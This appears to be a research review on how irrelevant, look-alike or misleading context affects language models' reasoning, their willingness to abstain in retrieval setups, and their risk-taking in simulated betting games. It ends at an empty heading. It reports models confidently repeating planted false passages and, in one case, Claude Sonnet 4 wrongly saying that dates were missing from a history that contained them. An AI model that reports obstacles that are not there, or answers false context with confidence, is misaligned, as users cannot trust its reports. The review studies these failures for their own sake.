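Shuffling lowers accuracy when it breaks up the problem itself. Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026), in *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*, mixed the statements of a mathematics problem with those of other problems, and the average accuracy of five small open models fell from 89.5% to 55.1%. Good order seems to help a model use relevant text, but it may also make irrelevant text harder to ignore.

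The most realistic comparison used 306 questions about a user's past conversations. The full histories averaged about 113,000 tokens, while focused versions with only the relevant parts averaged about 300. Every model did better with the focused version. The full histories are longer, contain distractors and require the model to search, so the comparison doesn't isolate one cause. The difference in performance estimates how much a model could gain from perfect retrieval. A real retrieval system would sometimes pick the wrong passages and gain less.

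### Why similar text does more harm

Off-topic distractors also harm reasoning models less than on-topic ones do. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) gave seven reasoning models problems from 11 tests, either alone or with a random document, an unrelated chat, or a look-alike distractor that another model had written for the question. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 77.8 with no addition, 70.8 with the random document, 62.5 with the chat and 48.0 with the look-alike. On one test that requires combining facts from several documents, random text lowered its score by 3 points and look-alikes lowered it by 51.

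One exception to this pattern is DeepSeek-R1, which did worse on the same test with random documents (41.0%) than with look-alikes (63.3%). The paper's headline drop of up to 80% comes from a small model and is based on the harmonic mean, a kind of average that a single score near zero can drag down. But the ordinary average of the same 11 scores falls by about 45%.

Irrelevant text that resembles the evidence does harm partly because it draws the model's attention away from the evidence. Lee and colleagues found that a small Qwen model attended more to a distractor when it answered wrongly than when it answered correctly. They also found that models wrote longer reasoning when a distractor was more similar to the question, but not when the distractor was longer. The models apparently used the extra reasoning to work out whether the similar text was relevant.

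Gupta and colleagues help explain when checking an irrelevant passage leads to a mistake. They kept the number of these distractors fixed and varied how similar they were to the real problem. In the mathematics task, the similar distractors shared the problem's topic but required a different operation. In the analogy task, the model had to infer a hidden rule from examples, and the distractors followed a different rule. Similar distractors lowered accuracy in both tasks. They did not lower it in a third task, where the model traced a chain of changes from one thing to another, because the question named the things in the right chain. Similarity is therefore most harmful when the distractor suggests a different method and nothing in the question rules it out.

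This would also explain why models can ignore a lot of irrelevant text in some tests. In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026), models had to make a four-step deduction from a list that also contained irrelevant rules. Most stayed accurate with 32 such rules, and Qwen3.5-9B made no errors with 128.

Related text can even help when it doesn't contain the answer, by showing the model what kind of answer to give. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) gives an example in which Llama-3.1-8B completes a sentence about the language people speak in Argentina. The model's top continuations were "love" and "football", as in "the language of love". When a sentence about Russia's main language came first, they shifted to "Spanish".

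### Reading an opponent

Irrelevant text can affect what a model believes, how it acts on that belief, or both. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, measured belief and action separately. In their simplest game, a model and an opponent repeatedly choose between actions A and B, and a table gives the points for each combination. The opponent is one of two types. One type might play A 28% of the time and the other 63%, and the model has to infer the opponent's type from past rounds. It should then choose the best response, which is the action that earns the most points on average against that type.

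The researchers measured the model's belief by asking for it and by training a simple classifier to read it from the model's internal activity. Both measures barely changed when the researchers swapped the action labels, replaced them with Z and Y, or moved the description of the two types from after the history to before it.

Sobotka and colleagues then rewrote the game as a business story, with the same points and history, in which the model plays a chief executive choosing strategies against another firm. Models inferred the opponent's type about as well as before, but the smaller ones became much worse at estimating how often an opponent would choose each action. They suggest that the extra wording left these models less capacity for the game. The story also made the prompt longer, and they didn't test an abstract version of equal length, so the effect of the story can't be separated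 from the effect of length. The test covered only beliefs, so it doesn't show whether the story changed the models' choices.

Labels did change choices. Llama 3.1 70B often gave the best response a probability above 0.9 when it was labelled A, but a much lower probability when it was labelled B. When the researchers swapped the labels, the preference followed the letter A rather than the first position in the list. GPT-5.4 mini leaned towards B. An experimenter who always labelled the safe option A might therefore mistake these preferences for caution in Llama and boldness in GPT-5.4 mini.

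The researchers also tested the effect of relevant information. They gave Llama the possible payoffs and either none, two, or four candidate strategies for the opponent. Llama chose the best response most often with no candidates (94% of the time) and least often with four. Yet it was worst at identifying the opponent's type when it had no candidates. The researchers suggest that extra candidates may have given the model more ways to go wrong. But the three versions pose different problems, so the comparison can't show that the added strategies caused the errors.

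### Planning with unnecessary tools

Agents often receive a long list of tools, most of which they don't need for the task at hand. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Planning Benchmark*, added between two and ten tools that resembled the useful ones but served no purpose. In one condition the model wrote a whole plan in advance. In the other it saw the results so far and chose only the next one to three actions. Another model judged whether each plan was correct, with these percentages:

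| Model | Whole plan, original tools | Whole plan, extra tools | Next actions, original tools | Next actions, extra tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77.3 | 55.4 | 85.3 | 78.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.3 | 67.0 | 86.7 | 85.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.2 | 69.9 | 80.0 | 82.9 |

Errors add up over a whole plan. If a model has a 3% chance of picking a wrong tool at each step, it completes only 74% of ten-step plans without a mistake (0.97¹⁰ ≈ 0.74). Feedback may help, because a model that sees the result of a bad choice can correct it. The six open models lost little or no accuracy when the extra tools appeared, but even without them, at most a third of their whole plans were right.

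Newer models, including GPT-5.4, also generally had more difficulty meeting every requirement of a plan when *PlanningBench* (2026) gave them longer prompts. Those prompts differed in what they asked as well as in length, so they are weaker evidence about distraction than the extra tools are.

### Does longer reasoning help?

Longer reasoning gives a model more chances to either reject a distractor or build on it. Gema and colleagues tested this with questions that needed hardly any reasoning and always had the answer two. A prompt might mention an apple and an orange, give up to five irrelevant statements about probabilities, and then ask for the number of fruits.

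With probability statements as distractors, Claude Opus 4 was almost perfect when it wrote no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning grew longer. With Python code as distractors, its accuracy fell to about 80%. OpenAI's o3 was much steadier with the probability statements, and its accuracy with the code improved when it was told to reason more.

The researchers took five of DeepSeek-R1's answers to each question and ranked them by length. With five distractors, accuracy fell from 70% among the shortest answers to 30% among the longest. But when the researchers set the amount of reasoning themselves, R1's accuracy didn't fall in this way, so its long answers may have been a symptom of confusion rather than the cause. Opus 4 became less accurate under both methods, which is better evidence that the extra reasoning itself did harm.

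*Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) tested models that read images and found that the reasoning versions mentioned irrelevant details more often than the base versions, especially in wrong answers. A similar doubt applies to this result, because a model that writes more will tend to mention more of everything.

In other studies, reasoning helped. It raised scores on both the full and the focused conversations in Chroma's study, although a gap remained. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reasoned in writing before choosing an action, mostly avoided the preference for a particular letter that Sobotka and colleagues found in other models. Reasoning seems to help when the task needs several steps, and to be risky when the answer is obvious and the distractor is the only thing to reason about. The evidence for that risk comes mainly from 2025 models.

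Training can make models more resistant to irrelevant text. In Lee and colleagues' tests with look-alike distractors, a prompting method raised Qwen3-4B's average score only from 24.6 to 25.0. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, raised it to 31.5 when the reward depended only on the final answer, and to 33.4 when the model was also rewarded for picking out the useful passage.

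### Which way the errors fall

Most of these studies count errors without recording whether they were cautious or reckless, but Chroma's study found that this differed between models. When distractors were present, Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 often said they couldn't find an answer, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong one. Sonnet 4 also failed to find answers when given the full conversations. When it was asked how many days separated a gardening workshop from the planting of some tomatoes, it replied that the dates weren't in the history, although they were.

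Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on a test of social bias fell from 94.0% to 60.5% with look-alike distractors. Lee and colleagues describe such drops as misalignment, but a model that misread the question would also lose points. They also found that models became less certain of their answers as the number of distractors rose from zero to ten, which suggests unstable answers rather than a new, steady attitude.

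In a game of chance, whether irrelevant text makes a model look cautious or reckless may depend only on the number in that text. If a model playing the stopping game also reads about a different game and mistakenly uses that game's risk of loss, it will look cautious when that risk is higher than the actual one and reckless when it is lower.

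## How added documents change the willingness to abstain

Developers add documents that they expect to contain the answer, usually through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A search system picks the passages in a collection of documents that best match the user's question, and software places them in the prompt. The model can then use facts that it never learned in training. But the search can also return passages that don't settle the question, and the model must then either answer anyway or abstain.

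### When answering pays

Whether abstaining is prudent or merely unhelpful depends on the cost of a mistake. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses c points and abstaining scores 0. If p is the probability that the model's answer is right, answering earns on average

p − (1−p)c

which is more than 0 only if

p > c/(1+c).

With c = 1 the threshold is 0.5, and with c = 4 it is 0.8. A model with a 70% chance of being right should therefore answer when c = 1, since it would gain 0.4 points on average, and abstain when c = 4, since answering would lose 0.5 points on average.

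Many tests give no points for either a wrong answer or an abstention, which in effect sets c to 0, so guessing can only help. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proposes that test instructions state a confidence threshold t. *Answer or Abstain* (2026) gives the matching penalty as t/(1−t), so a threshold of 0.8 again corresponds to a penalty of 4.

A model may abstain less after reading documents because its answers are more likely to be correct, because it overestimates that likelihood, or because it now answers at a lower likelihood of being correct than it required before. Only the last is a change in its willingness to risk a wrong answer.

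### Sufficient context

The first clear measurements come from *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which defines a context as sufficient if some plausible answer to the question follows from the information in it. If the question is which country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. It becomes sufficient if the passage adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille. The answer doesn't have to be true, so a rater can apply the definition without knowing the right answer. To label many questions, the researchers gave Gemini 1.5 Pro instructions and one worked example. Its labels matched those given by people on 93% of 115 difficult cases.

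The models abstained less often when they had documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without documents and 52% with them. Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 18.6%, while GPT-4o's fell only from 34.4% to 31.2%.

Joren and colleagues suggest that any contextual information may raise a model's confidence and so make it more likely to give a wrong answer than to abstain. But the documents also made many more questions answerable. Gemini's 100% abstention rate without documents comes from FreshQA, where the answers change over time, so it had good reason to abstain. The added context came from web pages chosen to support the answers, and it was sufficient for 77.4% of the questions. If Gemini had answered all of those and abstained on the rest, its abstention rate would have been 22.6%. The actual rate was 18.6%, so nearly all of the drop could be a sensible response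 to better information.

Results for Mistral 7B, a small model, also show that a model can abstain less without making more mistakes. On Musique, whose questions require combining several facts, adding documents cut Mistral's abstentions from 29.8% to 11.8%. Its wrong answers also fell, from 63.6% to 59.4%, because its right answers rose from 6.6% to 28.8%. On HotPotQA, another test set, it abstained slightly more often with documents than without.

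Questions with insufficient documents are a better test of overcommitment. There were 52 of these among the 115 cases that people had labelled. The last two columns of this table apply the payoffs above, in points per 100 questions:

| Model | Right (%) | Abstained (%) | Wrong (%) | Score, c = 1 | Score, c = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.1 | 61.5 | 15.4 | +8 | −38 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 7.7 | 73.1 | 19.2 | −12 | −69 |
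| Gemma 27B | 9.6 | 55.8 | 34.6 | −25 | −129 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.6 | 53.8 | 36.5 | −27 | −137 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 9.6 | 50.0 | 40.4 | −31 | −152 |

A model that always abstained would score 0. Only GPT-4o scores higher than that when the penalty for a wrong answer is 1, and no model does when it is 4. The sample is small, and the models weren't told of any penalty. These figures show that models answer too readily when the documents are insufficient, but not that the documents caused it, because there was no matching run without them.

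### Answering selectively

A system that abstained whenever the rater labeled the context insufficient would lose many right answers. On the main test sets, the leading models answered 35–62% of such questions correctly. Some of these needed only a yes or no. In others, the passages supplied one missing fact and the model had learned the rest in training.

Joren and colleagues instead combined the sufficiency label with the model's own estimate of whether its answer was right. They used logistic regression to turn these two signals into a probability that the answer was wrong. The system withholds an answer when that probability exceeds a limit set by its operator. A hospital could set a stricter limit than a company that uses the model to collect ideas. With this method, the share of right answers among those given rose 2–10% for Gemini, GPT and Gemma models. It didn't help Gemma 27B on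 Musique, where the fitted formula gave the sufficiency label no weight.

Training worked less well. The researchers trained Mistral 7B on examples in which a fifth of the answers were "I don't know", but afterwards it abstained on at most 2.2% of questions, less often than before the training.

### Passages that contain a wrong answer

A context can be sufficient to answer a question and still be wrong. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan (2026) tested three open models of 3.8 to 8 billion parameters on the same questions with different sets of five passages. In one condition, the passages looked relevant but none contained the answer. In another, Setiawan replaced the correct answer in one passage with a wrong one of the same type, for example changing the singer Tami Lynn to Anne Archer.

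The models were told to abstain if the passages didn't contain enough information. When the answer was missing, they answered at most 1% of the questions. With a misleading passage, they answered 41.6% on average, ranging from 13.6% to 74.3% depending on the model and the question set. Setiawan also tried four other procedures. Across all five, the models gave 2,350 answers to questions with a misleading passage. Of these answers, 59.6% repeated the planted error, 36.2% were wrong in some other way and 4.3% were right.

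The models very rarely answered when the passages lacked the answer, which is evidence against the idea that *any* context makes models overconfident. They answered mainly when a passage seemed to contain an answer. But Setiawan also instructed them to use only the passages, which makes abstaining the natural response when the passages don't contain the answer.

The models were arguably not reckless in repeating the planted error. They were following their instructions, and they got only 12% of these questions right without passages, so they seldom knew anything that contradicted the false passage. One of Setiawan's procedures repeated each question without passages and abstained if the model was confident in a conflicting answer. This cut the answer rate with misleading passages to 13.3%, but with correct passages it also withheld about half of the model's correct answers.

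A model's confidence doesn't reliably reveal these errors. Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026), in *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, sampled 15 answers to each question from three open models. Each question came with no passage, a correct passage, or one that another model had rewritten to mislead. Correct passages made the models more accurate and more certain. On some questions, misleading passages turned mostly right answers into mostly wrong ones, while the models' uncertainty, calculated from token scores, stayed low. A system that abstained only when the model was uncertain would still give many of these wrong answers.

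### True statements about something else

A passage can also mislead without being false. *MISLEADQA*, by Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026), has 959 multiple-choice questions that include an option to abstain. A question might ask for California's minimum wage on January 1, 2015. One passage gives the correct figure, a second correctly gives the figure for 2016, and a third falsely gives the 2016 figure as the one for 2015. The researchers tested six open models of 8 to 32 billion parameters, and counted only the questions that a model answered correctly without a passage.

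When the models saw only a true passage about the wrong year, place or person, they switched to its answer in 29.3% of cases and abstained in 12.2%. A false passage made them switch in 75.4% of cases. OLMo-2-13B raises the 29.3% average, because it switched in 72.8% of cases while the other five models averaged 20.6%.

Adding the correct passage lowered the two rates to 0.9% and 21.0%. When the models received both a correct and a false passage, they chose the wrong answer 38.1% of the time if the false one came first and 3.9% of the time if the correct one did.

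Part of the problem was that models often failed to detect the mismatch. When asked in a separate request whether a true but inapplicable passage applied to the question, they correctly answered no only 62.4% of the time. Even when a model had classified such a passage correctly, it chose the passage's answer in 20.3% of cases.

Wang and colleagues then told the models to use only applicable passages, not to correct them from memory, and to abstain if applicable passages were missing or conflicted. When the models saw only a true but inapplicable passage, abstentions rose from 12.2% to 77.9%. The models chose the passage's wrong answer about half as often (15.1%), but their right answers fell from 56.8% to 7.0%. With a 1-point penalty for each wrong answer, this change would lower their score from about 26 points per 100 questions to −8. With a 4-point penalty, it would raise the score from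 −67 to −54, still far worse than always abstaining. The models looked much more cautious, but about three quarters of the extra abstentions replaced right answers. Much of that loss came from following the instruction, which kept them from using what they knew.

### Warnings and stated penalties

Developers can also add text that directly urges caution. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) added warnings to 500 questions from Indian medical entrance exams. The strongest warning was that the information might be insufficient and that the model should answer cautiously if uncertain. It lowered average stated confidence by about one point for GPT-5 and by four points for GPT-4o-mini, the largest drop among five models. Ignoring the warning was arguably reasonable, because the questions still contained all the clinical details and accuracy hardly changed.

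In a second test, the researchers replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". The models chose this option in only 15.6% to 38.2% of cases. GPT-5 was the most accurate model on the original questions but chose the new option just 19.2% of the time. However, it gave a wrong answer with more than 80% confidence on only 18.6% of questions, compared with 42.8% for GPT-4o. A weakness of the test is that the questions still contained all the medical facts, so a model that had worked out the removed answer had no accurate option and may have chosen the closest one.

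Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, told six models from 2024 exactly how many points they would get for a right answer, a wrong answer and an abstention. (The paper calls abstaining "refusing", but the questions are harmless.) In the most extreme setting, a right answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, so answering could never help. The models still abstained only 6–42% of the time on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. When the researchers replaced the question with a gamble that had the same payoffs, the models declined it 93–99% of the time. The models could evidently work out when a gamble was bad, but often failed to do so while also answering a question. They also abstained on some questions when even random guessing would have earned points on average, which suggests that their errors came from a lack of competence rather than a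 preference for risk.

Models scored better when the answer, their confidence and the final decision were requested separately. With a penalty of 8, which makes answering worthwhile only above 89% confidence, GPT-4o's average score per GPQA question rose from −3.21 to −0.05. The reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 also improved, but none of the three reached the score of 0 that always abstaining would have earned. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) also reports that scores on hard questions fall well below zero as the penalty rises.

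How a prompt offers abstention can affect a model's abstention rate far more than the stakes do. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four small open models with a stated threshold of 0.75. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 points, when it should have raised it. The models hardly responded to the stakes, so someone who saw only the jump to 91% could mistake it for caution about risk. Moon also reports that four larger frontier models tested by Kalai and colleagues abstained more as the threshold rose, but at 0.75 and 0.9 they still scored lower than they would have by always abstaining.

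### Questions that no document can answer

Unanswerable questions are the most direct test of whether documents make models too willing to answer, because better information can't explain a drop in abstention on them. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable, such as how many eggs tigers lay. With a search tool, the models' accuracy on answerable questions rose from 55.5% to 68.8%, but their abstention rate on unanswerable ones fell from 54.7% to 47.7%. One small model, Hermes3-3B, accounts for more than half of that fall. Its abstention rate dropped from 60.8% to 27.5%, while the average for the other eight dropped only from 52.7% to 50.2%.

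The effect also depended on what the search returned. The six models in this analysis abstained on 16–20% of unanswerable questions when all the passages seemed to support an answer, and on 89–99% when all the passages indicated that there was no answer. The two groups contain different questions, so the passages may not explain the whole gap. But adding documents that explained why a question had no answer raised abstention by 3.6 points on average.

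Added documents mostly make models more willing to answer rather than abstain, but the size of the effect depends on the model and the documents. The effect is strongest in small open models when a passage appears to contain an answer. In larger models it is a few points on unanswerable questions, and passages with no apparent answer can make abstention more likely. None of the experiments with documents included a leading model from 2026.

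## Prompt detail and risk in betting games

A betting game requires a series of decisions, and the result of each bet joins the context for the next. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) had six models play a simulated slot machine and found that more games ended in bankruptcy as the prompts became more detailed. This seems to show that added detail makes models more reckless. A 2026 revision for the NeurIPS conference adds controls that help narrow down the cause. The "addiction" in the title refers to patterns of play that clinicians look for in human gamblers, and the researchers don't claim that models feel cravings.

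### A losing slot machine

The model starts with $100, and in each round it can bet or stop and keep its balance. A bet wins 30% of the time, and a win pays three times the stake. Each dollar bet therefore changes the balance on average by

0.3 × 3 − 1 = −$0.10.

This holds for any bet size and after any run of wins or losses, so a player who wants the highest average balance should stop at once.

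Bankruptcy depends on both how much a player bets and how long it keeps playing. Betting the whole $100 bankrupts the player in one round 70% of the time. With $10 bets, going bankrupt within ten rounds takes ten straight losses, which has a probability of about 3% (0.7¹⁰). But a player who never stops will eventually go bankrupt. At $10 a round the average loss is $1 a round, so the $100 lasts 100 rounds on average, and at $50 a round it lasts 20.

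In half the games every bet was $10, and in the other half the model could choose any amount from $5 to $100. The prompt always showed the balance and the results of past rounds. Lee and colleagues then added any combination of five short modules:

- Goal: set your own target amount and base your decisions on it.
- Reward: maximise your reward.
- Pattern: a hidden pattern may exist.
- Payout: a win pays three times the bet.
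- Win rate: the chance of winning is 30%.

The five modules make 32 combinations, and each model played 50 games with every combination under each betting rule. These are the averages over all 32:

| Model | Bankrupt, $10 bets | Bankrupt, free bets | Average free bet | Rounds with free bets | Average loss with free bets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.0% | 21.3% | $23.5 | 5.5 | $11.0 |
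| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.0% | 6.3% | $10.8 | 7.6 | $7.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.1% | 48.1% | $44.8 | 3.9 | $27.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.0% | 20.5% | $17.6 | 27.5 | $51.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.4% | 72.3% | $20.0 | 28.5 | $59.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.0% | 5.4% | $23.8 | 7.7 | $17.0 |

Every model went bankrupt more often with free bets, but a higher bankruptcy rate did not always mean a larger average loss. Claude went bankrupt less than half as often as Gemini but lost nearly twice as much money on average. It made small bets for 27 rounds, while Gemini made a few large ones. Of Gemini's 769 bankruptcies, 320 came from a single large bet in the first round.

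The researchers also tracked the share of its balance that a model bet in each round. Betting aggression is the average of this share, and extreme betting is how often it reaches one half. Loss chasing measures how much the share rises after a loss. If r is the share bet in the losing round and r′ the share bet in the next, each loss counts as

max(0, (r′ − r)/r).

After a single loss, the bet's share of the remaining money rose by 58% with free bets and by 10% with $10 bets. This share rises after a loss even if the bet stays the same, because less money remains. A player who bets $30 out of $100, loses, and bets another $30 out of the remaining $70 has raised the share from 30% to 43%, which counts as a 43% rise. Lee and colleagues therefore treat the measure as exposure to risk after a loss rather than as escalation of the bet.

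### Module count and bankruptcy

The central result comes from the pooled free-bet games of GPT-4o-mini, Claude, Llama and Gemma, in which the bankruptcy rate rose from 11.5% with no module to 16.3% with one and 59.0% with all five. The table includes the rates for the numbers of modules in between. Its "all prompts" figures are weighted averages of the two columns to their right.

| Modules in the prompt | All prompts | Both payout and win rate stated | One or neither stated |
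|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.5% | – | 11.5% |
| 1 | 16.3% | – | 16.3% |
| 2 | 25.0% | 20.0% | 25.6% |
| 3 | 33.4% | 27.7% | 35.9% |
| 4 | 43.9% | 42.0% | 46.8% |
| 5 | 59.0% | 59.0% | – |

Lee and colleagues think these results fit the idea that "the model gets more material to justify risk" better than the idea that more context makes the model careful. They may be right, but the table can't establish that the amount of material matters.

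Prompt length is an unlikely cause. The five modules together add only a few dozen words, while Du and colleagues measured losses from blank padding that was thousands of tokens long. The researchers did not test neutral modules, such as a sentence about the casino's carpet, which would have shown whether any extra detail has the same effect.

The larger problem is that prompts with more modules are more likely to include any particular one. The goal module appears in 20% of prompts with one module, 40% of those with two, and so on up to 100% of those with all five. If it alone raised the bankruptcy rate from 10% to 60% and the other four did nothing, the average rates for prompts with zero to five modules would be 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60%, which is close to what the experiment found. The goal and reward modules did add more bankruptcies than the pattern and win-rate modules.

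The effect of stating the odds is also hard to isolate. Prompts with both the payout and the win rate had more bankruptcies overall, because they tended to contain more modules. At equal module counts they had fewer, by 5 to 8 points. This lower rate could come from the odds making models more careful, from the goal module appearing less often in these prompts, or from both. The two-module prompt that states both odds leaves out the goal module, which appears in four of the other nine pairs. With three modules, the goal is in one third of the prompts that state both odds and five sevenths of the rest. With four, it is in two thirds of the prompts that state both odds and all of the rest. Comparing each prompt with the same prompt plus the two odds modules would separate the two effects.

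### What a goal does

In a second game, which gives a cleaner test, the model can leave each round with its balance or choose one of three investments. In the version for Llama and Gemma, these offer a 50% chance of 1.8 times the stake, a 25% chance of 3.6 times, or a 10% chance of 9 times. All three return 90 cents per dollar on average, so choosing the 10% chance adds risk without changing the average loss. Lee and colleagues used only four prompts here, with no module, the reward module, the goal module, or both.

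Across all six models, the bankruptcy rate was just under 19% with no module or with the reward module alone, and just under 36% with the goal module alone or with both. The reward module serves as a rough control for added text, since it made the prompt longer but barely changed the bankruptcy rate, with or without the goal module. The goal module also raised the share of choices for the riskiest investment from 26–32% to 38–42%. Its effect on the bankruptcy rate ranged from 33 percentage points for GPT-4o-mini to 4 for Llama and 0.3 for Gemma.

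The extra risk may be rational. Suppose a player at the slot machine wants to turn $100 into $300. Betting everything once succeeds 30% of the time. Betting $10 at a time succeeds only about 8% of the time, because the steady losses usually use up the money first. Large bets are therefore the better way to reach a target well above the current balance. The prompt included an instruction to set a target, so some of the apparent recklessness may come from following the prompt.

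The models raised their targets during play in 25–37% of games with the goal module and in almost none without it, counting only goals they stated outright. Following instructions doesn't explain these increases, and raising the target gives a player a new reason to keep betting.

Instructions of similar length can produce very different play. In Dubedy (2026), *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models*, GPT-4.1 played slot machines as a rich, middle-income or poor person. The rich character had $10,000 and an instruction to preserve wealth, and played 1.1 rounds on average. The middle-income character had $500 and a goal of steady growth, and played 7.8 rounds. The poor character had $50 and an instruction to take calculated risks, and played 37.4 rounds out of a possible 50. The balance and the instruction changed together, so the experiment doesn't show which mattered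 more. Accumulating wins and losses seem to have had little effect. The poor character's risk ratings hardly changed over the rounds, and GPT-4.1 rated a machine with a 50% chance of winning only about 6 points out of 100 fairer than one with a 35% chance.

### Betting again after a loss

Free betting lets a model choose its bets, but it also allows bets above $10. To separate these two effects, Lee and colleagues tested three commercial models with all five modules in the prompt, either requiring them to bet a set maximum every time or letting them bet any amount up to that maximum. Averaged over the three models, the bankruptcy rate was higher with free bets at all four maximums tested, by 7 to 45 percentage points.

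Larger bets can't explain this. With a $70 maximum, Gemini bet less on average when it could choose the amount ($48) than when the bet was fixed ($65), but it went bankrupt more often (62% of games versus 20%). It also played twice as many rounds when it could choose. The GPT models often didn't bet at all when the bet was fixed at $70. GPT-4o-mini placed a bet in 36% of those games, compared with every game in which it could choose the amount. When the researchers compared games with the same total amount staked, the gap between the two kinds of game shrank but didn't disappear.

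Letting the GPT models choose their bets wasn't enough to bankrupt them, either. With no modules in the prompt, neither model went bankrupt at any of the four maximum bets. With all five modules and a free choice of bets up to $70, GPT-4o-mini went bankrupt in 40% of its games and GPT-4.1-mini in 56%.

A further experiment gave Llama one additional freedom at a time:

| Betting rule | Bankrupt | Bet again after first loss | Average rounds | Average bet |
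|---|---|---|---|---|
| $70 every round | 2% | 18% | 1.0 | $67.8 |
| Model picks one bet up to $70 and keeps it | 5% | 45% | 1.9 | $36.6 |
| Model picks a new bet up to $70 each round | 85% | 100% | 15.9 | $30.9 |
| Model picks a new bet up to $100 each round | 80% | 100% | 15.1 | $31.1 |

Llama's risk rose sharply when it could revise its bet, even though its bets became smaller. Lee and colleagues attribute this to loss chasing, which can happen when a player chooses a new bet after a loss. Part of the difference may arise because a player who can revise the bet can always try a smaller one, while a player with a fixed bet who has just lost $70 has $30 left and would have to risk all of it to bet again. But this doesn't explain why, under the second rule, Llama stopped after its first loss more than half the time, even though it could often have afforded another bet of the same size.

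To test whether the models kept betting because they favored risk or because they hadn't worked out that the game was a losing one, the researchers added a statement that the game loses money on average and that stopping at once is best. With free bets up to $70, bankruptcy fell from 32% to 2% for Gemini, from 15% to 0% for Gemma and from 82% to 47% for Llama. The two GPT models never went bankrupt in this test, with or without the statement. The payout and win-rate modules give only the numbers, while this statement gives the conclusion. The drops for Gemini and Gemma suggest that they hadn't reached that conclusion themselves, although they may simply have followed what amounts to advice to stop. In either case, longer prompts led to less risk here. Llama still went bankrupt in nearly half its games, so a missed calculation can't fully explain its betting.

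At least in Gemma, bold betting partly reflects a pattern in the model's internal activity, not just random variation. Lee and colleagues compared this activity before unusually bold and unusually cautious bets, controlling for the model's balance and the number of rounds played. When they removed the difference from Gemma's activity in new games, its average bet fell from 6.6% to 2.8% of its balance. Adding the difference raised its bets by more than random changes of the same size did.

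### Emotional stories and the Iowa Gambling Task

A prompt can also contain text unrelated to the odds or the player's goal. Ho, Zhu and colleagues tested whether emotional stories affect how language models play the Iowa Gambling Task in *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?* (2026). Psychologists introduced the task in 1994 to study people with damage to a frontal region of the brain.

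The player starts with a loan of $2,000 and draws from four decks over 100 rounds. Decks A and B pay $100 a draw, and C and D pay $50. Some draws also bring a penalty, and the penalties in A and B are large enough that those decks lose money in the long run. The player doesn't know this at the start. Penalties are frequent in A and C but rarer and larger in B and D, so deck B can look good for many rounds. The score is the number of draws from C and D minus the number from A and B.

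Before the game, the model wrote a story of about 100 words meant to make it feel happy, sad, angry or anxious, without naming the emotion. The researchers put the story into the conversation as the model's answer to a question about how it felt. One angry story described a friend who lost a job after months of hard work.

The study also varied how the model received its history. One agent saw a full list of past choices and results. A second kept a growing record of its reasoning and the game's replies. A third wrote itself short strategy notes, which it updated using the last three rounds. Ho and colleagues reported these average scores for the first 40 rounds, first without a story and then with an angry one:

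| Model | Full list | Growing reasoning | Short notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-20b | 9.2 / 9.2 | 1.9 / 3.6 | 7.7 / 7.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | −5.0 / −5.8 | 4.8 / 1.3 | 5.1 / 4.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −4.1 / −11.7 | 0.0 / 0.1 | 1.8 / 0.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −4.0 / −8.3 | −2.7 / −6.7 | 5.0 / 0.2 |

None of the 12 differences between the calm and angry games was statistically significant. The researchers also compared profits and the scores for each block of 20 rounds, bringing the total to 48 tests. Two were significant, about as many as chance would produce. But the angry score was lower in nine of the 12 pairs, and each condition had only 18 runs. With short notes, the experiment could easily have missed a shift of two or three choices in every 20 rounds. It rules out a large, general effect of anger, but not a small one.

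Some narrower effects appeared, but in different directions. With the full list, an angry story made Qwen2.5-7B settle on one deck about 11 rounds earlier, while GPT-oss-20b settled later. With short notes, GPT-oss-20b recovered less well from a bad first 20 rounds if it had started with an angry story. Ho and colleagues looked for these patterns after finding no general one, so some may be due to chance. The calm games had no story, and a dull story of the same length might have had similar effects.

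The form of the history made a larger difference than anger did. The three smaller models did worst with the full list, while GPT-oss-20b did best with it. The smaller models got their best calm scores with short notes, but the agent that used notes also had an extra step to think about its strategy, so the shorter context may not explain those scores. Qwen2.5-7B with growing reasoning scored exactly zero in every calm run, which means it drew equally often from good and bad decks. It sampled widely but learned nothing, so a count of the decks it tried would have suggested active exploration.

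### Newer models

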